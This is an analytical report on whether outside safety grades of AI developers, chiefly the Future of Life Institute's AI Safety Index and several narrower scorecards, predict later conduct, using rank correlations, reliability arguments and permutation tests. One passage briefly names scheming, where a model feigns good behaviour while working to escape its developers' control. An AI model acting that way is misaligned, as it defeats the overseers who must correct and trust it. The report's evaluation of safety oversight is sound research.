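# Do external safety rankings of AI developers predict their later conduct?

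## Who grades AI developers on safety, and what the grades measure

Only a few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and their rivals in China and Europe include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. Researchers and governments worry that people could use these models to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and that developers could lose control of more advanced ones. Much of what the companies do about these risks is voluntary and not public. Since 2023 several outside bodies, called *raters* below, have published grades or scores that compare developers on safety or transparency.

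A grade summarizes evidence about the past, but many people use it to predict what a developer will do. A regulator may use it to decide which company needs watching, and an engineer may use it to judge which employer will keep its word. No rater appears to have published a comparison of its old grades with what the developers did next. Any such comparison has to start with what went into the grades.

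### Frameworks, system cards and commitments

Raters work mostly from texts that developers publish about themselves.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies usually consist mainly of conditional promises. For example, a company might promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of skill at hacking, and to pause if it cannot do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses a somewhat fuller definition, under which the company also justifies how its practices keep risk at an acceptable level.

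A *system card* (some companies say *model card*) is a developer's safety report on a particular model. It describes what the company tested the model for, what it found and which safeguards it added. Unlike a framework, which applies to models that do not exist yet, a system card covers a finished model and should come out with it.

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law requires. Two sets matter most here. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed at the White House to test their systems before release, protect the files that contain a trained model, and publicly report what their systems can and cannot do. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a larger and more international group pledged to write safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk and conditions for pausing development. Twelve signatories had published a framework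 by the time Stelling and colleagues did their assessment.

Safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework.

### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

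The broadest ranking is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six developers, and the fourth, *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine.

The institute's staff begin by choosing companies and indicators. An indicator is a single topic on which companies visibly differ, such as whether a developer lets outsiders test a model before release. The 2026 edition has 37 of them in six domains:

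- Risk Assessment: the tests that a company runs on its current leading models.
- Current Harms: how those models score on public safety tests, along with matters such as privacy, watermarking and military use.
- Safety Frameworks: the content of the published policy.
- Existential Safety: plans and research for keeping control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability: legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
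- Information Sharing: openness about products and risks, and positions on regulation.

Staff then collect evidence on every company for every indicator and arrange it in grading sheets with links to the sources. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, and the rest comes from news reports, public benchmark results and the work of other research groups.

A questionnaire to the companies supplements the public record. The first one had 85 questions, and OpenAI declined to take part. The 2026 version has 35 questions on subjects that companies rarely discuss in public, such as whistleblowing policies and internal use of unreleased models. Five of the nine developers answered it.

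Answering the survey also affects the grade directly. In the first edition, a company that did not engage with the survey lost one grade step in the transparency domain, and since 2025 engagement has been a separate indicator. Meta answered neither 2025 survey, then answered in 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI did not respond in 2026, for the first time, and fell from fourth to seventh. Both companies' grades also changed in other domains, so the survey can explain only part of these shifts. Still, the index partly measures a company's willingness to deal with the institute.

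The sheets and survey answers then go to a panel of outside experts. The 2026 panel had seven members, most of them professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance. Panellists give each company a letter grade from A+ to F in the domains they know well. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so a company does not gain when its competitors get worse. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so one panellist may grade mostly on outside testing and another on bug bounties. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the panellists agreed.

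The panellists' letter grades are converted to numbers on the US university grade-point scale, where an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Each domain score is the average across panellists, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores. In 2026 Anthropic's domain grades ranged from D+ in Existential Safety to B+ in Information Sharing, and its overall score was 2.66, or C+.

### The grades from 2024 to 2026

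The table gives the rank, letter grade and score for every developer in all four editions. The figures come from the Future of Life Institute's own reports, including the July and December 2025 editions of its *AI Safety Index*.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence cut-off* | *27 November 2024* | *24 June 2025* | *8 November 2025* | *3 June 2026* |
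| Anthropic | 1st, C, 2.13 | 1st, C+, 2.64 | 1st, C+, 2.67 | 1st, C+, 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 3rd, D+, 1.32 | 2nd, C, 2.10 | 2nd, C+, 2.31 | 2nd, C, 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2nd, D+, 1.55 | 3rd, C−, 1.76 | 3rd, C, 2.08 | 3rd, C, 2.01 |
| Meta | 6th, F, 0.65 | 5th, D, 1.06 | 6th, D, 1.10 | 4th, D+, 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 4th, D, 1.11 | 6th, F, 0.62 | 5th, D, 1.12 | 5th, D−, 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | 8th, D−, 0.98 | 6th, D−, 0.87 |
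| xAI | 5th, D−, 0.75 | 4th, D, 1.23 | 4th, D, 1.17 | 7th, F, 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | not graded | 7th, F, 0.37 | 7th, D, 1.02 | 8th, F, 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | 9th, F, 0.33 |

The cut-off date for evidence matters more than the publication date. The fair grade to compare with an event is therefore the *grade in force*, meaning the latest one whose evidence was collected before the event. For xAI's release of its model Grok 4, that is the D xAI received in the July 2025 edition. That edition came out on 17 July, after the release, but the Future of Life Institute notes that its scoring does not reflect the release.

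The same three companies have held the top three places throughout, and the gap below them is wide. In December 2025, Google DeepMind scored 2.08 in third place and xAI scored 1.17 in fourth. The order below third place means much less because the scores are so close. Only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in that edition, and 0.01 points separated Z.ai from Alibaba in July 2026. The letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C between the last two editions because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28.

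Changes in scores over time are also hard to interpret, because the grading method changed too. The number of indicators went from 42 to 33, then 35, then 37, and the panel's membership changed each time. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between July and December 2025 and then fell by more than half. Its practices may have improved and then worsened that quickly, but a change in what panellists counted could also have produced some of the rise. The July 2025 report acknowledged that its method was rather Western-centric and might lower Chinese firms' scores, and the December panel gave those firms credit for practices required by domestic regulation.

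### Narrower scorecards

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, scores only the text of safety frameworks. Its first ratings, in 2024, also covered system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues dropped these because companies differ so much in how much they publish, and because a paper may record a one-off experiment, whereas a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something.

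They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological risks. A criterion earns 0% if the text does not mention it, 25% if the treatment is partial with sparse detail, and 75% or more if the treatment is thorough. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". The criteria carry different weights, but their four groups (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process) count equally. One researcher initially scored three groups and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed everything for consistency.

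Scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are aspirational and come from industries with decades of practice. A more useful benchmark is the 54% a company would score if it copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which placed third.

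The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and several other universities, measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, each based on whether a company has made a certain piece of information public. Thirty-four cover what goes into building a model, such as the sources of its training data, the pay of the people who label that data, and the energy and water consumed. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and the precautions taken. The remaining thirty-six cover what happens after release, such as how many people use the model, how often the company enforces its usage rules, and whether it reports incidents of misuse.

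Only ten of the hundred indicators concern safety in the narrow sense of risks and mitigations, and even on those a developer earns credit for publishing test results whether they are reassuring or alarming. The ranking is therefore very different from the institute's. IBM leads with 95 points out of 100, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney come last with 14. The average is about 41, down from 58 the year before. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are in a middle group with DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both rank near the bottom of the AI Safety Index.

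Here too, scores depend partly on cooperation. Wan and colleagues asked companies to write reports on their own practices, and gathered public information themselves on six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and the researchers acknowledge that a company's effort considerably influences its score.

The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman ran the last of the four, a website named AI Lab Watch, alone. He listed actions that companies could take against extreme risks, grouped them in seven weighted categories and scored each company on the public evidence. Testing for dangerous capabilities carried the most weight, at 27%. Preparation for *scheming*, in which a model feigns good behaviour while working to escape its developers' control, was second at 21%. In its July 2025 version, AI Lab Watch (2025) gave scores of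 27% to Anthropic, 21% to Google DeepMind, 17% to OpenAI, 5% to Meta, 3% each to xAI and Microsoft, and 1% to DeepSeek.

Stein-Perlman acknowledged how much judgment went into these figures, writing on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." When he announced the scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), he said he saw it mostly as a collection of information. A reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers if he felt uneasy about them, and he answered that they conveyed real information and were much better than any existing substitute. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores only show how things looked that year.

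### Where the raters agree, and why

The AI Safety Index, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch all rank Anthropic first but differ on the companies below it. SaferAI places Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind about four times Meta's score. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to SaferAI's exclusive focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework is more definite about how the company models threats and monitors systems after release, while DeepMind's uses wording that leaves more to the company's discretion. The other raters also credit published research and system cards, and DeepMind has more of these.

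The raters' agreement at the top is weaker evidence than it seems, because they borrow from one another. The July 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index used SaferAI's assessment for its Safety Frameworks domain. In 2026 the index's panel scored that domain itself, but used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence. The Future of Life Institute also draws on AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research, and the first edition of its index used the Stanford transparency score as an indicator. An error or omission in one scorecard can therefore be repeated in another.

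### Promises, disclosure, practice and measured behaviour

Raters use four types of evidence. *Written promises* are statements about what a company will do or stands for. *Disclosure* is whether it makes information public. *Reported practice* is what it does, according to its own accounts or to journalists and researchers. *Measured model behaviour* is how its models perform in tests run by outsiders.

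None of the raters publishes a breakdown like this, so the one in the table below is original to this report and based on the raters' short descriptions of their indicators. For the AI Safety Index, it uses the 37 indicators of July 2026 and assumes that panellists weigh all indicators within a domain equally, though they don't have to. For AI Lab Watch, it uses the site's category weights and counts planning as promises and sharing risk information as disclosure.

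| Scorecard | Written promises | Disclosure | Reported practice | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 34% (10 indicators) | 17% (8) | 41% (15) | 7% (4) |
| SaferAI | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AI Lab Watch | 6% | 8% | 86% | 0% |

(The first row does not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

Ten indicators in the AI Safety Index count as promises. Four are the framework indicators, and the other six cover the company's strategy for existential safety, its legal structure, the quality of its whistleblowing policy, and its stance towards the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. Another eight indicators count as disclosures. They cover the methods behind capability tests, the openness of the whistleblowing policy, the standing instructions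 given to models, the specification of how models should behave, reports to the G7, the institute's survey, incident reporting, and public candour about extreme risks.

Reported practice covers fifteen indicators: the other five on risk assessment, three on safety research and internal monitoring, five from Current Harms (safeguards against tampering, watermarking, privacy, military use, and the record of major incidents), and one each on whistleblowing culture and the company's lobbying. Several indicators could reasonably go in a different category. A reader might count the Seoul indicator as practice, for example, since it concerns whether companies kept a pledge. Moving it would shift less than two points from one column to another and leave the last column unchanged.

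That last column holds four public benchmarks, which test behaviour such as whether a model refuses harmful requests and stays honest under pressure. All four belong to Current Harms, one of six equally weighted domains. Measured behaviour could therefore have made up at most a sixth of the overall grade, even if every panellist had ignored everything else in that domain. The share has been small across editions, with benchmarks making up four of the nine Current Harms indicators in 2024, five of eight in July 2025 and four of seven in December 2025.

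Reported practice is the largest category in the AI Safety Index and the closest to what people usually mean by conduct. Some of the evidence comes from journalists, who have revealed things companies wanted to keep quiet. But the institute relies solely on the developer's own account for much of it, including the tests a company runs before a release.

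## What it would mean for a grade to predict conduct

*Predictive validity* is how well a score correlates with an outcome measured later. The idea comes from testing, where a university entrance exam has predictive validity if applicants with higher marks later do better in their courses. To check a developer's grade in the same way, an analyst needs a cut-off date for the evidence behind the grade, an outcome from after that date, and a record of that outcome for every company in the ranking, including those where nothing happened. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) uses evidence up to 8 November 2025, so an analyst could check whether the companies that scored higher in it were more likely to publish a system card with each model they released in 2026.

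Predictive validity is different from accuracy about the present. A grade can fairly summarize what a company does today and still be a poor forecast, because the company may behave differently next year.

Agreement among raters also doesn't show that a grade predicts conduct, because raters who use the same evidence can make the same mistake. Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong, since a score for written commitments might predict what a company's next policy contains, while a broader grade predicts something else.

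Finally, a rater's grades may predict the same rater's next grades. This is the easiest prediction to check, but the grades may agree partly because the indicators and panellists are mostly the same. Of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), 35 came from the previous edition, and six of the seven panellists had also worked on that edition. If those six misjudged a company in December for reasons that still applied in July, the two grades would agree, but both would be wrong.

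### How stable the rankings have been

The usual measure of how far two orderings agree is Spearman's *rank correlation*:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Because the differences are squared, one company that moves three places lowers the result more than three companies that move one place each.

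The table applies the formula to the eight companies in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

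The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63), or 0.79. The ranking looks stable almost entirely because of the top three companies. Among the other five, the rank correlation is only 0.10. Trivial differences in score can also change the overall figure. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba in July 2026, and if Alibaba had finished just ahead instead, the overall correlation would have been 0.71.

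The next table repeats the exercise for each pair of consecutive editions, including the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). All the correlations were calculated for this report from the overall scores in the previous section. The last column compares a company's earlier score with the later change in its score.

| Editions | Companies in both | Rank correlation, all companies | Rank correlation below the top three | Earlier score against later change |
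|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to July 2025 | 6 | 0.77 | −0.50 (3 companies) | 0.26 |
| July to December 2025 | 7 | 0.96 | 0.80 (4 companies) | −0.61 |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | 8 | 0.79 | 0.10 (5 companies) | 0.43 |

With so few companies, chance alone can change these numbers a lot. Still, they fit the impression from the raw scores that the index consistently separates two groups but orders the lower group poorly.

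The Foundation Model Transparency Index has been far less stable. Wan and colleagues report scores for six companies that have appeared in every edition. In 2023 the order was Meta (54 points), OpenAI (48), Google (40), Anthropic (36), AI21 Labs (25) and Amazon (12). In 2025 it was AI21 Labs (66), Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31). Meta fell from first to last, and OpenAI from second to fifth. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.66, so companies that ranked higher in 2023 tended to rank lower in 2025.

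Much of this reflects a change in the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones. But new indicators can't be the entire explanation, because the order had already shifted between 2023 and 2024, when the indicators were identical. AI21 Labs rose from fifth of the six to first in the seven months between those editions, and the rank correlation between them is only 0.26. The researchers had changed how they collected evidence. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves, and in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. AI21 Labs earned roughly half of its 2024 points from information it had not previously made public.

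Some of the later decline was real, though. Meta published a technical report for its Llama 2 model but none for Llama 4, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. A ranking can therefore be unstable because the companies changed, the test changed, or both.

### Level and change

Forecasting a company's conduct can mean predicting how good it will be at a later date, usually compared with its competitors (the *level*), or whether it will get better or worse (the *change*). A company can remain the best of the group while its own standards fall.

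Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that, according to the index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. These were the four highest-scoring companies in that edition of the index. A forecast that the leaders would keep their pause commitments was therefore wrong, even though they stayed ahead of the other companies.

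Rank correlation cannot detect a shared decline. If every company's practices got worse by the same amount, the order would not change and the correlation between the two rankings would be 1. Scores on an absolute scale could in principle show the decline if the rater applied the scale the same way each time.

The last column of the table above shows that the two kinds of forecast can differ. The ranking was fairly stable in all three periods, but the link between a company's score and its next change went from weakly positive to clearly negative and back. In the second half of 2025, the two lowest scorers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, gained the most (0.65 and 0.50 points), while Anthropic gained 0.03.

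Random error tends to make low-scoring companies appear to improve. If a company's score is too low by bad luck in one edition, its next score will probably be higher even if the company changes nothing. Critics should therefore be careful about concluding from such a pattern that low grades shame companies into improving, though grading may have some such effect.

The distinction matters because people use the grades for different purposes. A customer choosing a supplier today mostly needs to know the level. An employee who joins Anthropic or OpenAI because of its promises needs to know whether the company will still keep those promises in two years, which depends on change.

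### From a grade to an outcome

Anyone who uses a grade to forecast harm relies on four premises:

1. The grade reflects the company's documents.
2. The documents reflect what the company does.
3. The company will go on doing what it does now.
4. What the company does largely determines what happens.

Raters can miss or misread documents, and the grade would then not reflect those documents accurately. For six companies that did not write their own transparency reports, Wan and colleagues had both researchers and an AI agent search for public information. Their index measures only whether information is public, but both searches missed a lot of relevant material. The agent found material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and it missed material that they had found on an average of eight.

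A company's documents may not reflect its practices. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores may be too low for companies with strong internal practices but sparse documents, and too high for companies that make detailed promises and don't keep them. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

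Whistleblowing is one of the few areas where the institute could compare a policy with a record. Its reviewers found that the record did not match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta, for example, had a reasonable policy but was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from disparaging the company. These cases don't show how often documents are misleading in general, since journalists are more likely to report on whistleblowers whom a company has treated badly.

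A company's practices may also change after it is graded. Until August 2025, Anthropic trained its models on consumers' conversations only if the users had opted in or the company had flagged the conversation for a policy violation. It then started using conversations unless users opted out. The change came about two months after the evidence cut-off for the July 2025 index, in which Anthropic ranked first. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed bans on military uses. Competition, new management or a large contract can change a company's practices much faster than raters update their grades.

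The link from practice to outcomes may be the weakest. A company can follow its own procedures and still cause harm if the procedures are bad. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities but sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Such a company could score well on their criteria, which cover whether a process exists and not whether it works. Outsiders also influence outcomes. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that had used its coding tool to try to break into about thirty organizations, with a few successes. Safeguards affect the chance of such an event, but so do the attackers' skill and how useful the model is to them.

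Weaknesses in the four links compound. Suppose each link had a correlation of 0.8, which would be high for social science, and each stage depended on earlier stages only through the one immediately before it. The correlation between the grade and the final outcome would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41.

Predicting whether a company will publish a system card doesn't require the last premise in the chain, because publishing the card is itself conduct. Grades that rest mostly on documents should therefore predict later disclosure better than they predict harm. A rater that wanted to claim more would have to test each kind of outcome separately.

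### Events that are already in the grade

A test of a grade's predictive validity is worthless if the grade is already based partly on the conduct it is supposed to predict. This overlap is called *contamination*, and it makes the grade look like a better predictor than it is.

One example is Major Safety Incidents & Response, an indicator the Future of Life Institute introduced in 2026. It covers publicly reported incidents in which a company's AI products caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded. xAI's entry describes how people used its chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real people in January 2026. Researchers found that Grok had created about three million sexualized images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children.

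xAI's overall grade fell from D in December 2025 to F in July 2026. An analyst who compared the July grades with incidents from the first half of 2026 would find a very low grade next to a very serious incident. This would be no evidence of prediction, because the panellists knew about the incident when they gave the grade. The grade in force in January was the D.

But the incident probably accounts for only a small part of xAI's drop. xAI's grade for Current Harms, the domain that contains the new indicator, was already an F in December. Its grades fell more in two other domains, from D to F in Governance and Accountability and from C to D in Information Sharing. OpenAI's entry under the new indicator lists several deaths and lawsuits, yet its Current Harms grade rose from C− to C.

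Outsiders can't recalculate the grades without the incidents, because the indicators have no fixed weights. They could do this with SaferAI's ratings, whose weights are published.

Other indicators, such as those on whistleblowing and the Seoul commitments, create the same difficulty for other outcomes. An analyst who wants to test whether the index predicts broken promises must check that the panellists hadn't already counted that promise in their grades.

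Raters can still take past incidents into account. The Grok incident of January 2026 may well help to forecast xAI's conduct in 2027, but the same event can't be both evidence for a grade and the outcome that the grade predicts.

Using the grade in force removes most contamination, but the analyst also has to date conduct by when it happened. In January 2026, a court unsealed filings that made allegations about how Meta's leadership had handled minors' access to companion chatbots. Meta disputed that account. Even if the allegations are true, they concern older decisions, so they can't be used to test whether a December grade predicted what Meta did next.

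### Doing better than a simple forecast

Companies' habits tend to persist, so a forecast that each company will do what it did last year will often be right. This forecast takes almost no effort to make, and it is the natural baseline for judging any grade.

Suppose six of nine companies published a system card with every major model last year, and eight of the nine behave the same way this year. A forecast that every company will repeat last year's behavior is then right about eight of them. A forecast based on grades that was right about seven, or 78%, would be less accurate. To be useful, the grades would have to help a reader identify the one company that changed, without wrongly predicting change at the others. Statisticians call this kind of improvement over a simpler forecast *incremental validity*.

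In two of three editions of the AI Safety Index, a crude forecast predicted the order of companies better than the full previous ranking did, even though the forecast discards most of what the institute published. The forecast is that the top three companies in one edition will stay ahead of the rest in the next, with companies in the same group counted as tied. Its rank correlation with the actual order is 0.88 for July 2025, 0.87 for December 2025 and 0.85 for July 2026, compared with 0.77, 0.96 and 0.79 for the full previous ranking.

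These figures, also original to this report, concern the index's own later rankings, not conduct. But the same comparison could be made with real outcomes. If a list of three familiar companies predicts later conduct as well as the full index does, the detail in the index adds nothing to the forecast. That detail may still be valuable for other reasons, such as helping a company see what to fix.

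### How unreliable measurement limits prediction

A score is *reliable* to the extent that repeating the measurement would give the same result. A bathroom scale that shows a different weight each time is unreliable, and its readings can't predict much. A scale that always adds five kilograms is reliable but wrong, so reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a good forecast.

The mathematics is simple. Treat each observed score as a true value plus random error, and define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between companies. If the errors in the grade and in the outcome are unrelated to the true values and to each other, then:

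observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of grade × reliability of outcome)

A true correlation can't be greater than 1, so the observed correlation between a grade and an outcome measure can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the grade had a reliability of 0.81 and the outcome measure had one of 0.49, the highest possible observed correlation would be 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, even if safety practice completely determined the outcome.

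The observed correlation can exceed the ceiling by luck in a small sample, or because the two measures share errors. For example, if journalists write more about one company than another, the extra coverage could affect both that company's grade and its count of known incidents. The formula applies strictly to ordinary correlations between scores and only approximately to rank correlations.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to publishing a reliability figure. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. Wan and colleagues report that the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions in 2025, up from about 85% in both earlier editions. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Companies initially earned about 31 out of 100 points on average, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. The scorers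 therefore achieved about three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is good.

But those two people were looking at the same evidence, so their agreement rate doesn't measure how much a score depends on the evidence provided. After companies saw their initial scores, they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators each. This raised scores by almost ten points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points, while only 11 points separate Anthropic from OpenAI in the final ranking. The evidence in the file can therefore matter more than who scores it.

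SaferAI's researchers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, so readers cannot tell from the published scores how often two people working separately would have agreed. But Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so an outside team could score the same frameworks again and compare the results.

Outsiders have less evidence about the reliability of the AI Safety Index because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual panellists' grades confidential. Averaging should make the grades more reliable, since one panellist's harshness partly cancels out another's leniency. If any two panellists' grades had a correlation of 0.5, standard theory gives the average of seven a reliability of about 0.88, and the average of three a reliability of 0.75. The lower figure may be more accurate for some domains, because not every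 panellist grades every domain.

The 2026 edition shows one disagreement among reviewers, over the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. The governance grades of Z.ai and DeepSeek both fell from D to F between December and July. Their governance may have worsened, or the panel may have judged missing evidence more harshly.

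Without reliability figures, a weak correlation between grades and later conduct would be hard to interpret. The grades might contain little information about future conduct, or noisy measurement might be hiding a good deal of it. The institute could help settle this by publishing the panellists' individual grades anonymously.

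## How much nine firms and rare events can show

The latest AI Safety Index grades only nine companies, so the grades could match later conduct well or badly by luck. A *permutation test* shows how easily that happens. The calculated figures below are original to this report unless the text names a source.

### Testing a ranking against chance

Suppose a rater ranks four firms, and an analyst later ranks the same firms by how often they published system cards on time. Four firms can be ranked in 24 orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). If the first ranking were unrelated to the second, all 24 orders would be equally likely, so the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24, or 4.2% of the time.

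The method also works when the match is imperfect. The analyst calculates the rank correlation between the grades and every possible outcome order, then finds the share of orders with at least as high a correlation as the real one. Lane's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)* gives an example with five items in which the two orders differ only by a swap of the last two items, for a rank correlation of 0.90. Of the 120 possible orders, one matches perfectly and four, including the real one, differ by a single swap of neighbours. Five of the 120 orders, or 4.2%, therefore do at least as well as the real one.

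By convention, researchers count a result as evidence against pure luck if this share is 5% or less. In the one-sided test used here, the analyst predicts in advance that better grades go with better conduct and counts only agreement in that direction. The table shows the lowest rank correlation that passes. The thresholds come from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, and the last column comes from *Probabilities of the Spearman Correlation*.

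| Firms | Possible orders | Rank correlation needed | Chance of reaching it by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 1.000 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.900 | 4.2% |
| 6 | 720 | 0.829 | 2.9% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.714 | 4.4% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.643 | 4.8% |
| 9 | 362,880 | 0.600 | 4.8% |

With four firms, the result fails the test if just two firms adjacent in the ranking trade places. With nine firms, the test tolerates more mismatch between grades and outcomes. But if the outcomes matched the grades except that the first and sixth firms traded places, the correlation would be 0.583 and the result would narrowly fail.

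If the grades fail the test, that is weak evidence that they are useless. Even if the true correlation between grades and a harmful outcome were 0.41, as in the earlier example of four links, the grades of nine firms would pass the test only about one time in four, by a standard approximation.

These nine firms are nearly the entire population of leading developers, so there is almost no wider group to draw conclusions about. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) has the same problem, because it covers nearly all the safety frameworks that twelve developers have published. It treats its statistics as statements about the process that produced the revisions. That approach suits grades too, since anyone who uses them as a forecast wants to know what the same process will produce next.

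### Two groups and the traits they share

If the AI Safety Index really contains only two groups, three leaders and six others, far fewer results are possible. Suppose exactly three firms keep a certain promise. The best result for the index is that these are the three leaders. There are 84 ways to choose three firms out of nine, so this would happen by chance one time in 84, or 1.2%.

A single exception would make this result much weaker. If two of the three leaders and one other firm keep the promise, the probability of the ranking doing at least that well by luck is 23%, because 19 of the 84 possible trios include at least two leaders. One of these trios has all three leaders, and the other 18 have exactly two.

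Even the perfect result would only make luck an unlikely explanation. Any other trait that the three leaders share and the other six lack would fit the outcome equally well, with the same 1 in 84 probability of matching by luck. If the leaders were also the three firms with the highest AI revenue, for example, ranking firms by revenue would predict the outcome as well as the index does. Size, age and home country could also explain the result, even if they match the grades less closely. Statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of such a trait from that of the grade, because it needs firms that have only one of the two, and there may be none.

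A larger scorecard has the same problem. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on whether their public documents showed that they had fulfilled the 2023 commitments. The average score was 53%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If the ranking were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 8,008, so luck is an implausible explanation.

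But all six were also among the first seven companies to sign the commitments, and several are among the world's largest technology companies. Two of the 30 indicators concern a forum or mechanism for sharing information, so membership itself may also have earned points. The scores can't show whether joining the forum makes a company keep its promises, or whether companies with big policy teams tend both to join and to keep their promises.

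### When nothing has happened yet

The outcomes that people fear most are also the least useful for testing grades. If nine firms each went two years without causing a catastrophe, that would give 18 *firm-years* of observation, and the risk could still be high.

If the risk per firm-year is r, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n independent firm-years is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

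(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is close to 3/n when n is large. This is known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch and colleagues explained it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some surgeons were calling new operations safe after a small number of patients had undergone them without a serious complication.

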